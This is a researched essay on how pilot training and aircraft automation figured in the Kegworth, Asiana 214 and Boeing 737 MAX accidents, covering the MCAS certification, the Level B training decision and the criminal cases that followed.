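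### Haste, workload and silence

Boeing and British Midland both taught pilots to identify an engine problem before acting on it, but this crew did not. In the simulator, almost every engine problem had ended with a shutdown, and Trimble was not surprised that the pilots did what they had practiced when they were under pressure.

They still had time to discover the mistake. But the captain was flying by hand, and the first officer was handling the radio, reading checklists and trying to program the flight management computer for the unplanned landing. He spent two minutes on the programming without success. About seven minutes after the vibration began, the captain started to review what they had seen, but air traffic control interrupted him with new instructions and he did not resume. By then the left vibration gauge had fallen to a little above normal.

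Many passengers and three flight attendants had better information than the pilots because they saw flames or sparks from the left engine. When the captain announced that he had shut down the right engine, some passengers were puzzled, but they told no one. The three attendants later said that they had not heard him mention the right engine. Passengers tend to assume that the pilots already know about such problems, and cabin crew learn not to disturb the pilots in an emergency. Trimble concluded that the accident could have been avoided if any of the three attendants had taken the initiative to tell the pilots, but he noted that airlines did not train cabin crews and pilots to share such information.

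### Recommendations on training

Six weeks after the crash, the AAIB recommended that the CAA warn pilots that smoke or a smell of burning could accompany severe engine vibration. It also asked the CAA to review pilots' attitudes to the vibration gauges, an unusual request because it concerned what pilots believed about an instrument they already knew how to read.

In March 1990 it added several recommendations on training:

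- specific instruction on how vibration gauges can help to identify a damaged engine
- simulator practice for pilots new to electronic displays, before they carry passengers
- practice in reprogramming the flight management computer during an unplanned diversion
- joint exercises for pilots and cabin crew
- a review of whether pilots needed more technical knowledge and more practice in making decisions when no checklist fits

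When the full report came out that October, the Transport Secretary told Parliament that the CAA was already acting on its recommendations (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 October 1990 vol 177 cc862-3W*, 1990).

### How much a better differences course might have changed

Trimble listed five factors behind the crew's response: the symptoms were outside their training and experience, they reacted prematurely, they did not take in the instrument readings, the shuddering stopped by coincidence and misled them, and no one told them about the flames. He did not name missing differences training as a cause. A better course for the -400 might have helped the crew with the readings, but it would have done little about the coincidence or the cabin's failure to report the flames.

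The strongest argument for blaming the course is that both pilots were new to the display and had never practiced reading it during a failure. But nobody knows whether the first officer misread it. He could not remember what he had seen, and he may have looked during the roughly six seconds between surges when the left engine's main readings were fairly steady. A simulator would not have reproduced the whole emergency either, because even after the accident, British Midland's simulators could not combine high vibration with fumes.

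A correct list of differences between the 737-300 and the 737-400 would not have addressed the captain's distrust of the vibration gauge, because the -300 already had the improved system and only the gauge's appearance changed on the -400. His distrust came from earlier jets and should have been corrected in 1987, when he moved to the 737 and took the full-length course. That course taught him the new aircraft's systems but did not tell him that the gauge he had learned to ignore was now worth watching.

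## Asiana 214, 2013: a pilot moving from Airbus to Boeing automation

The Kegworth captain's full-length 737 course left him with an outdated belief about one gauge. In 2013 a captain at Asiana Airlines, a South Korean carrier, took a full course to move from the Airbus A320 to the Boeing 777, with about two months of classroom and simulator training. He still believed afterward that the autothrottle would always stop the airplane from flying too slowly. On 6 July that year, he was flying a 777 into San Francisco when the airplane became too slow. The autothrottle did not prevent this, and the airplane hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

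### Surveys of pilots in computerized cockpits

Researchers had documented such gaps since the 1980s. Wiener (1989) studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years and reported the results to NASA in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*. The 757 was an early "glass cockpit" airliner, with computer screens in place of many dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the airplane, but among those with more than a year's experience on it, about 55 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20 percent agreed that the flight management system had modes or features they did not understand.

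The ratings could not show what had surprised the pilots. In a survey first published in 1992 and included in the collection *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual incidents. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. They averaged 944 hours on the airplane.

| Pilots | Automation still surprises me | There are modes I don't understand |
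|---|---|---|
| All who replied | 67% | 45% |
| Under 1,200 hours on the 737-300 | 79% | 51% |
| No earlier glass cockpit | 72% | 54% |
| Earlier glass cockpit | 42% | 11% |

Pilots with more experience on the airplane reported fewer surprises, but a third or more of those with at least 1,200 hours still reported them. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more willing to answer. Only 19 respondents had flown a glass cockpit before.

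The incidents are more informative than the ratings. Twenty-eight reports described the automation changing mode without a command, which could sharply change the rate of climb or descent. Another 54 concerned data entry. The main problem was that the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at once. An entry that one version accepted could fail in another, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. This often happened when they were short of time, and it sometimes contributed to the airplane violating an altitude restriction. The FAA can assign this kind of software update to Level A, where reading a bulletin is enough.

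Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300 in 15 simulator sessions. The crews learned the basic operations quickly, but their mistakes and questions in the later sessions showed that many did not understand how the parts of the system worked together. For example, a pilot could explain what the autothrottle did in a normal takeoff but have difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted one. A simulator experiment that Sarter and Woods published in 1994 found the same pattern. Pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding appeared in unusual situations with little time to think.

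They doubted that ordinary flying would fill these gaps, because pilots could avoid the modes they did not understand and so had little reason to learn them. According to Learmount, an FAA review of modern cockpits similarly found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of the automation, and it criticized their training.

### A high approach in clear weather

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the San Francisco crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The captain was still training on the 777 but was an experienced pilot, with 9,684 flying hours according to Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014). He had flown the Boeing 737 and 747 before becoming an A320 captain in 2007. Before this flight, he had flown the 777 for 33.5 hours over eight flights with instructors. The instructor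 beside him had 3,208 hours on the 777 but was supervising a trainee for the first time.

The weather was clear. The runway's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent. Air traffic control asked them to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The captain's settings made the airplane descend too slowly, and at the five-mile point it was about 400 feet too high. He had to lose height and speed together. Test pilots who later tried the approach from this point in a simulator could not establish a stable descent by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's descent-rate limits.

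### How the autothrottle stopped controlling speed

To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change. Pilots use it to climb or descend to an altitude they have set. The autothrottle adds power to climb or reduces it to descend, and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. But the captain had already set the altitude to 3,000 feet, in case he had to abandon the landing. The airplane was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb.

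The captain disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. When he moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move them. HOLD is harmless in an ordinary flight level change descent, because the engines should be at idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. But the captain was now flying by hand, so no automatic system was controlling speed.

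The 777 had a backup that pilots called "wake-up". If the airplane became too slow with the autothrottle disconnected, the autothrottle would reengage and add power. This did not work in HOLD, because the autothrottle was still engaged. A pilot who had disconnected the autothrottle therefore had better protection than one who had left it in HOLD.

The crew also nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, which show the pilots where to point the nose, and then switching the instructor's back on. The autothrottle would have returned to holding the selected speed if both had been off at the same moment, but the instructor switched off only the captain's.

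Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reprints much of the NTSB's timeline. The target speed for the final approach was 137 knots.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 84 | The captain selects flight level change |
| 77 | The thrust levers reach idle and the autothrottle enters HOLD |
| 35 | The airplane passes 500 feet at 137 knots, with the engines still at idle |
| 19 | At 219 feet and 122 knots, the lights beside the runway show that it is far too low |
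| 11 | An alert sounds at 124 feet and 114 knots |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | Speed reaches its lowest point, about 103 knots, near 39 feet |

At 500 feet the airspeed matched the target but was still falling. Both pilots' displays showed "HOLD" for more than a minute, until just after the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward. Neither pilot noticed the change to HOLD, nor did the first officer watching from the seat behind. The NTSB did not find this surprising, because research shows that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

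### What the captain expected

The captain told investigators he believed the autothrottle would always keep the selected speed while it was on. He thought that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle would take over again as soon as the pilot let go. He also expected it to apply full power if the airplane reached its minimum speed, as a protection called alpha floor does on the A320. He also said he was not confident in his understanding of the 777's automation and needed to study more.

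This looks like negative transfer. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member at the time and later its chairman, made the connection in an article for Informa Markets. When the airplane sank below the correct path, the captain pulled back on the control column to raise the nose. Sumwalt wrote that this would have worked on the Airbus because the autothrottle would have added power. It would usually have worked on the 777 too, but the autothrottle was in HOLD, so pulling back slowed the airplane.

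But his Airbus experience cannot be the whole explanation, because people with far more time on the 777 held the same belief. Investigators described the accident's sequence of settings to several Asiana instructors. One predicted that the autothrottle would keep controlling speed and push the levers forward again when the pilot released them. Another did not know which mode the autothrottle would be in. Two answered correctly. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the 777 simulator since 2006 said he learned that HOLD removed the low-speed protection only when Boeing updated a manual in 2012.

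Unlike the Kegworth crew, the captain relied on a protection that was usually there. His belief in it was hard to correct through experience because the 777 would behave as he expected on almost every flight.

### What the transition course taught

The captain started the course in March 2013, finished simulator training by the end of May and began supervised flights in June. He had completed every step required so far and was partway through the 20 flights and 60 hours under supervision that Korean rules required.

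Instructors had demonstrated wake-up to him in the simulator, and he told investigators that he was "astonished" that the airplane would do this. Nobody showed him the exception, so an accurate demonstration of the 777 made it easier for him to believe, wrongly, that the protection was always available. More simulator time on the same demonstration would probably have made him more confident in that mistake.

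The pilot did get one hint, when a ground instructor reportedly told his class that he had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and called this an "anomaly". The airplane had worked as Boeing designed it, but a trainee who hears of an anomaly will think of a rare fault and will not change his idea of how the system normally works. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, Sumwalt noted at the NTSB's June 2014 meeting that an Asiana instructor knew of these cases and took no apparent action to change the training.

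Asiana's chief 777 pilot said that the information about HOLD was in Boeing's operating manual but not in the airline's course, and that he thought pilots were aware of it. Sumwalt later wrote that Boeing's manuals did not mention the situation. The NTSB formally found only that Boeing's documentation described the system inadequately. A pilot could perhaps have worked out the danger from the manual, but only if he already suspected a problem.

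The course also gave the captain little practice in visual approaches, which he had to fly that day. All his earlier landings in the 777 had used the radio beam, and Asiana did not require visual approaches during supervised flights. He therefore had to judge the descent with little experience of doing so in this airplane, when he most needed to watch his speed. In its slides on *Operational Factors*, the NTSB described him as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, and argued that more manual flying would help pilots cope.

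In its letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation A-14-37 through -51* (2014), the NTSB asked that Boeing revise the demonstration to also explain and show when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. The board wanted airlines to teach this to every 777 pilot.

### Warnings from test pilots

The FAA had known about the problem since 2010, when one of its test pilots, flying a Boeing 787, was alarmed to see the speed fall in flight level change with the autothrottle in HOLD. He had not expected this despite having 500 hours on the 777, whose autothrottle logic is essentially the same. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013) reported his surprise, which investigators learned about when they interviewed him.

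He raised the matter within the FAA, and officials at EASA, the European regulator, also became concerned. In 2011 the FAA "strongly encouraged" Boeing to make wake-up work in every mode on the 787, according to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*. Boeing instead added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. In his separate statement on the accident, Sumwalt complained that nothing was done for the 777. That may be slightly too strong, since the simulator instructor remembered a 2012 manual update, but the information had clearly not reached Asiana's trainees.

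An investigator pointed out at the 2014 meeting that Boeing had used this logic on all its widebody airliners since the 767 in the early 1980s. Crews had flown these airplanes safely for three decades, which suggests that the trap was rarely dangerous, but instructors could also have misunderstood the system all that time without finding out.

### Design or airmanship

The NTSB put the main blame on the crew. Its probable cause has four parts:

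- the crew mismanaged the descent
- the captain unintentionally turned off automatic speed control
- the crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately
- they were too slow to abandon the landing once they knew they were low and slow

The National Transportation Safety Board listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately. The other factors were poor communication between the pilots, the captain's inadequate training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

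Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed but argued that the design had contributed to this. AIN's *Asiana Critical Boeing 777s Autothrottle Design* (2014) reported that the airline also complained that the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery near the ground. Boeing answered that the crew had "numerous cues" and rejected the finding about complexity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash*, John Cashman, a former chief 777 test pilot, said at an earlier hearing that automation was there "to aid the pilot, not replace the pilot".

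Boeing had a good case about the final half minute of the flight. The captain did not check the airspeed for at least 24 seconds, and the instructor for at least 17. Either of them could have saved the airplane by checking the airspeed and pushing the thrust levers forward, without knowing anything about HOLD. Asiana's rules also required them to abandon the approach at 500 feet, because the airplane was descending too fast with too little power.

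But the pilot's failure to watch the airspeed was connected to his misunderstanding of the automation, though the case for airmanship treats them as separate. A pilot who is sure that a machine is controlling the speed will turn his attention to something else, especially when he is tired and struggling to stay on the correct flight path. The NTSB named expectation and reliance on automation among the reasons for the poor monitoring. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that designers trying to make up for human unreliability had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types" (quoted in GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash*, 2014).

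The board also found that wake-up would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact if it had been available, and might have prevented the crash. Sumwalt wanted to recommend that Boeing redesign it, but his colleagues outvoted him three to one. They asked the FAA for better training, a panel on how best to teach automation, and a review of the 777's speed control to guide future designs.

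Training alone was a weak remedy. Four years after the crash, when the problem was much better known, Sumwalt asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD, and the captain got it wrong. Boeing eventually changed the logic so that it would. The change makes pilots safer if they never learned that the autothrottle would not wake up from HOLD, and those who still believe it won't will just watch the airspeed more closely than they otherwise might.

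## How 737 MAX differences training was set at Level B

Boeing's manuals described the 777's autothrottle, though inadequately. For the 737 MAX, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave a flight-control function out of the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. 737 NG pilots could then qualify on the MAX with Level B training, which they could complete on a computer.

The most detailed account of this decision is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed the two most senior managers of the MAX program. They could not interview Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who dealt with the FAA on training. Their commentary is severe, but they quote many of the internal emails, so readers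 can judge for themselves.

### Why the MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new airplane to compete, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. But the 737 sits low, because its designers expected passengers to board by stairs and ground crews to load bags by hand. The engines on the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, clear the ground by only 17 inches, compared with at least 29 inches on the 757. To make room for the larger engines, engineers mounted them farther forward and higher.

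This changed how the airplane handled at a high angle of attack. Adding power could push the nose up further, toward a stall, in which the wing loses lift. In a wind-up turn, a test maneuver that becomes steadily tighter, the control column's resistance also slackened as pilots pulled back, though FAA rules require it to change smoothly. Boeing tried to fix this with small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't work well enough, so it turned to software.

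That software, MCAS, pushed the nose down only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold. Boeing expected pilots to encounter it very rarely.

### The 2016 redesign

In the original design, MCAS activated only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load that presses people into their seats in a tight turn) were high. Airline pilots almost never fly in these conditions. MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

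Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Engineers extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has less effect when the airplane flies slower. They also dropped the G-force condition at those speeds, since a slow airplane can approach a stall without turning tightly.

The redesign made a false reading far more dangerous. MCAS used only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack vanes on each flight. If that vane read too high, MCAS could now push the nose down during an ordinary climb, about four times as far as before. It could do so again after the pilot corrected it.

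Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which is based on the 767.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One |
| Stabilizer movement | Once per activation | Could repeat |
| Strength | Limited, so pilots could counteract it more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How a pilot could stop it | Pull back on the controls | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

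In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer, and another engineer asked if this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but said that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Engineers and pilots met on 22 June and decided that the possibility of false sensor readings did not justify a redesign.

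### What simulator training would have cost

Boeing's sales of the MAX depended on keeping it similar to the NG. In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and MAX interchangeably. It would also reimburse training costs if the FAA required more than 10 hours of training or any time in a simulator.

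The House committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That seems to be the maximum, because reaching that total requires counting 115 airplanes that Southwest had an option to buy but had not ordered. The MAX program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that they were largely unaware of the contract.

They could have worried about simulator training without knowing about it. Even in January 2020, only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. In February 2015, Forkner warned both managers that the shortage would make a training level above B "unrecoverable" for the first customers. Leverkuhn said that the lack of simulators would have delayed the airplane's entry into service.

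Level B became a design goal. In May 2013, Teal gave senior colleagues a list of the program's main risks, which included keeping differences training to 16 hours or less at Level B. He mentioned an autopilot change that adding MCAS had made necessary. Seven years later, he told the committee that he did not recall MCAS ever being a training concern.

In July 2014, two years before the FAA made its decision, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX. The FAA had not agreed to this, and a supplier that found the announcement odd asked the agency whether it had.

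### The proposal to call MCAS part of Speed Trim

The 737 already had a function called Speed Trim, which moves the stabilizer to help the airplane hold its speed. In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed whether to present MCAS as a revision of Speed Trim. The problem, they wrote in Boeing's tracking system, was that every "new buzzword" meant changing manuals and training. They considered dropping the name MCAS.

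Participants at a Boeing meeting decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. According to a 7 June email summarizing the meeting, the reason was that "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

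Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had mentioned MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers many times over the years, and had called it new. Forkner and a colleague did describe it to Southwest in July 2014, on two slides of a 75-page presentation. The committee accepts that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim and that Boeing sometimes called it new, and notes that no senior officials were at the 2013 meeting. The email is still strong evidence that the employees chose how to describe MCAS based on how the description would affect training, before anyone had established what pilots needed to know.

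Boeing made a similar choice about the cockpit warning lights. In November 2012 it had a mock-up of a light that would come on if MCAS failed, but it later used the existing Speed Trim light for that warning instead. With a separate light, every pilot would have known that MCAS existed.

### Two requests on one morning

The FAA's Flight Standardization Board (FSB) was part of the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a Seattle office that was skeptical of Boeing's plans. In a May 2015 memo, an official listed six MAX systems that might need more than Level B training. The official thought at least one of them, which used the wing spoilers to adjust lift, would need training in a full flight simulator. MCAS was not on the list. The FAA later decided that Boeing had resolved its concerns about all six systems.

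At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the MAX program's leaders met in Everett, Washington, and approved the MCAS redesign. At 11:16 a.m., Forkner emailed an official in the Seattle office to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He assured the official that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

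The committee found no evidence that Forkner knew what the program's leaders had just approved, although the timing looks damning. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought someone should have told him, but neither could say whether anyone had. Forkner's description was roughly right for the old version of MCAS.

The FAA staff who set pilot training did not learn of the MCAS redesign until after the first crash. Boeing says that other FAA staff saw the expanded MCAS during certification flights, and that it told the agency several times about the wider speed range. In 2019, an international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents and had delivered information about MCAS in fragments to disconnected groups. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, calls this a "slice and dice" approach in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*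 (2021).

### The tests and the Level B decision

The FSB evaluated the MAX in July and August 2016. Boeing had pressed for an early indication of the training level, but the Seattle office refused to give one until pilots had finished T3, the test of the proposed course.

These tests could have revealed the danger of MCAS only if the FSB had simulated a faulty angle-of-attack vane at low speed with the flaps up. Its members had little reason to do so because, as far as they knew, MCAS operated only in extreme maneuvers, and their office had agreed a few months earlier that pilots did not need to read about it.

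On 17 August the FAA told Boeing it had provisionally decided that Level B training was enough. Forkner had emailed the news to 40 colleagues the day before, crediting more than three years of work by teams across the company.

In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the differences tables as well. An item missing from those tables cannot raise the training level, but the FAA had chosen Level B five months earlier, so this deletion did not cause that decision. It did affect the content of the training, because with MCAS gone from both the tables and the manual, an airline's instructors had no ordinary way to find out about it.

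### Forkner's messages

Between those two events, on 15 November 2016, Forkner saw MCAS operating at low speed in a MAX simulator. He told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing released the chat in October 2019, and it became the best-known evidence in the case.

The word "unknowingly" suggests that Forkner was honest in March, when he made his first request. It makes his January request harder to defend, because by then he had seen MCAS work in conditions where he had told the FAA it would not. His lawyer said that Forkner had been complaining about a simulator that wasn't working properly. This is possible, since Boeing was still developing the simulator, but MCAS did operate at low speed by then.

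Forkner's other messages show that he felt pressure to keep the training at Level B. In 2014 he suggested presenting one technique for adjusting the stabilizer as a basic piloting skill. When a colleague doubted that younger pilots, used to automation, would find it intuitive, Forkner replied that this was probably true, but "it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements". That December, he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders".

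After the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, he worked to keep foreign airlines and regulators from asking for more training. He told a sales director that Boeing would confront any regulator that tried to require a simulator. When one airline considered a three-hour session for its pilots, he told it that the only procedural difference between the NG and MAX once the engines were running concerned the landing gear handle. The committee found that he talked one customer out of simulator training. That December he boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

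The first MAX to crash, in October 2018, belonged to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. In June 2017 Forkner had complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, "maybe because of their own stupidity". He called the airline's staff idiots and wrote that he was trying to fix the problem.

A simulator session might have done little to prevent the accident. In a course written in 2017 from Boeing's documents, pilots would have practiced the differences Boeing had listed, with no exercise in which a vane failed and MCAS pushed the nose down. A session could still have helped if an instructor had happened to fail a vane and the simulator had reproduced the result accurately.

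### Boeing's reasons for leaving MCAS out

Boeing had a serious argument for not telling pilots about MCAS. Pilots already trained for a runaway stabilizer, a fault in which the electric motor drives the stabilizer toward one end of its range. They correct the airplane's pitch and switch off the motor, which also stops MCAS. If an MCAS fault looked like a runaway, pilots would respond correctly without knowing the cause.

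Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, added that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the airplane and leave out details that do not help them. This is reasonable as a general rule, because pilots have limited time and attention, and a manual that explains every piece of software can make the important information hard to find. Leverkuhn made the related safety argument that a pilot who flies an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon should not have to keep remembering which one it is.

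In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing still held that MCAS made no difference to pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or to flight safety. This closely matches the FAA's condition for assigning no training level. That position therefore depended on whether pilots would recognize the fault and respond in time.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, but it had evidence from its own simulator that some would take longer. On 1 November 2012 an engineer described sessions in which the failure occurred during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to reach the cutoff switch and judged the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the airplane from gaining too much speed.

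The assumed pilot reaction time mattered for the design as well as for training. Broderick explains in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* that a catastrophic rating would have required specific safeguards. Boeing chose the less severe "major" rating, partly because it expected pilots to respond within four seconds. Under that rating, MCAS did not need a second sensor.

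The engineer who reported the sessions asked whether "pilot training/knowledge" of the system would make the response quick enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow. The committee takes "the system" to mean MCAS. If so, one of the people assessing the risk had considered that pilots' knowledge of MCAS might be part of the protection. Boeing later removed information about MCAS from the manual. Its later internal notes are less clear because they refer to training pilots to recognize the runaway, and Boeing could fairly answer that every 737 pilot already had such training.

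The 2012 result is limited evidence because it came from one slow response in an unusual maneuver, with the earlier version of MCAS. But the pilot was a professional tester in a session about this very fault, and an airline crew would have had less reason to expect it. The result warranted more tests with ordinary pilots. Boeing instead repeated the 10-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 and, as far as the committee could discover, never gave it to the FAA. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had not known about it either.

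The comparison with a runaway stabilizer had other weaknesses:

- A failed vane can set off several warnings at once, including a shaking control column and false speed readings. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to this combination.
- A classic runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might take this for Speed Trim, which moves the stabilizer routinely.
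- On the NG, pulling back hard on the column interrupts a nose-down runaway. On the MAX, this did not stop MCAS, so a habit that worked on the old airplane would fail on the new one.

Boeing's four-second assumption followed FAA guidance, and the international panel could find no studies to support that guidance. A draft FAA review in early 2019 found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the certification rules. Congress later barred the FAA from delegating certification work on safety-critical features to manufacturers until the FAA has checked their assumptions about how people will respond.

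### Brazil's requirement

Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, instead kept MCAS on its list of differences between the NG and MAX and required pilots to learn about it. Pilots at Gol, the Brazilian airline that flew the MAX, therefore knew of MCAS, which most MAX pilots worldwide had never heard of.

This shows that a regulator could reasonably have treated MCAS as something pilots should know. It also weakens the argument that the only alternative to leaving MCAS out of training was expensive simulator time. Pilots can learn from a computer course that a function exists and what it does, so Boeing could have told them about MCAS and still asked for Level B.

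It is less clear how much protection the Brazilian training gave. To know what to do, a pilot would need to know that one faulty angle-of-attack vane can trigger MCAS repeatedly during a climb, not just that MCAS helps near a stall. Gol had no MCAS accident, but it flew only a handful of MAX airplanes for less than a year before regulators grounded them, so its record doesn't show whether the training worked.

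### The criminal cases

The House committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgment, but in January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026) reports that Boeing did not inform key FAA personnel of changes to the software before the agency set the training requirements.

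The department and Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied. Prosecutors said the misconduct was neither widespread nor the work of senior managers, but the House committee traced the pressure for Level B to the whole program and its leaders. Both accounts can be right, because managers can make a goal so important that employees mislead a regulator without being told to.

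Prosecutors then charged Forkner in October 2021, accusing him of concealing what he had learned about MCAS to protect the Level B decision. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that the government had made him a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of all four remaining wire fraud counts. The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Forkner committed a crime. It does not refute the evidence that the FAA's training staff worked from an outdated description of MCAS.

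The case against Boeing lasted much longer. In 2024 the Department of Justice concluded that the company had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Fortune (2025) reported that the plea deal fell through when Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it. On 29 May 2025 the department reached a new agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay about $1.1 billion and make safety reforms. The department argued that a trial could end with no further punishment.

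O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He held that he lacked the authority to reject the deal, although in his view it "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Insurance Journal (2026). The victims' families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled that the department had not violated the families' rights. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now found it too late.

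In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case because it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). According to ch-aviation, Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it keeps to the 2025 agreement. No court has convicted the company or any of its employees over what the FAA and pilots were not told about MCAS.

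## What the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews knew about MCAS

Three airline crews had to deal with MCAS acting on a false angle-of-attack reading. The first landed safely in Jakarta on the night of 28 October 2018. The second took off in the same airplane the next morning and crashed into the sea. The third crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, four months after Boeing and the FAA had described the fault to airlines in writing.

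Most of the evidence comes from two official reports: the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transportation safety committee, and the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau.

| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from Boeing about the fault | None | None | A bulletin, four months earlier |
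| Other warning | An engineer had told the captain about a new left sensor | Log entries about speed and altitude displays | None about the sensor |
| Left angle-of-attack reading | About 21° too high | About 21° too high | 74.5°, against about 15° on the right |
| Time from first MCAS activation to cutoff | About 3 min 40 s | The crew never cut it off | 38 s |
| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

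Pilots trim a 737 by moving the stabilizer until the airplane holds its pitch without a push or pull on the control column. They normally do this with electric switches on the control wheel. Two cutout switches disconnect the electric motor, and the pilots must then trim by hand, using a wheel beside their seats. On the cockpit scale, 4 units is neutral and lower numbers mean nose-down trim.

### Lion Air 43: a captain with his hands free

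The airplane had been losing speed and altitude readings on the captain's side for several days. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test did not reveal. The engineer told the captain of flight 43 about the new sensor, and the captain mentioned it in his briefing. An off-duty 737 MAX pilot sat in the spare cockpit seat.

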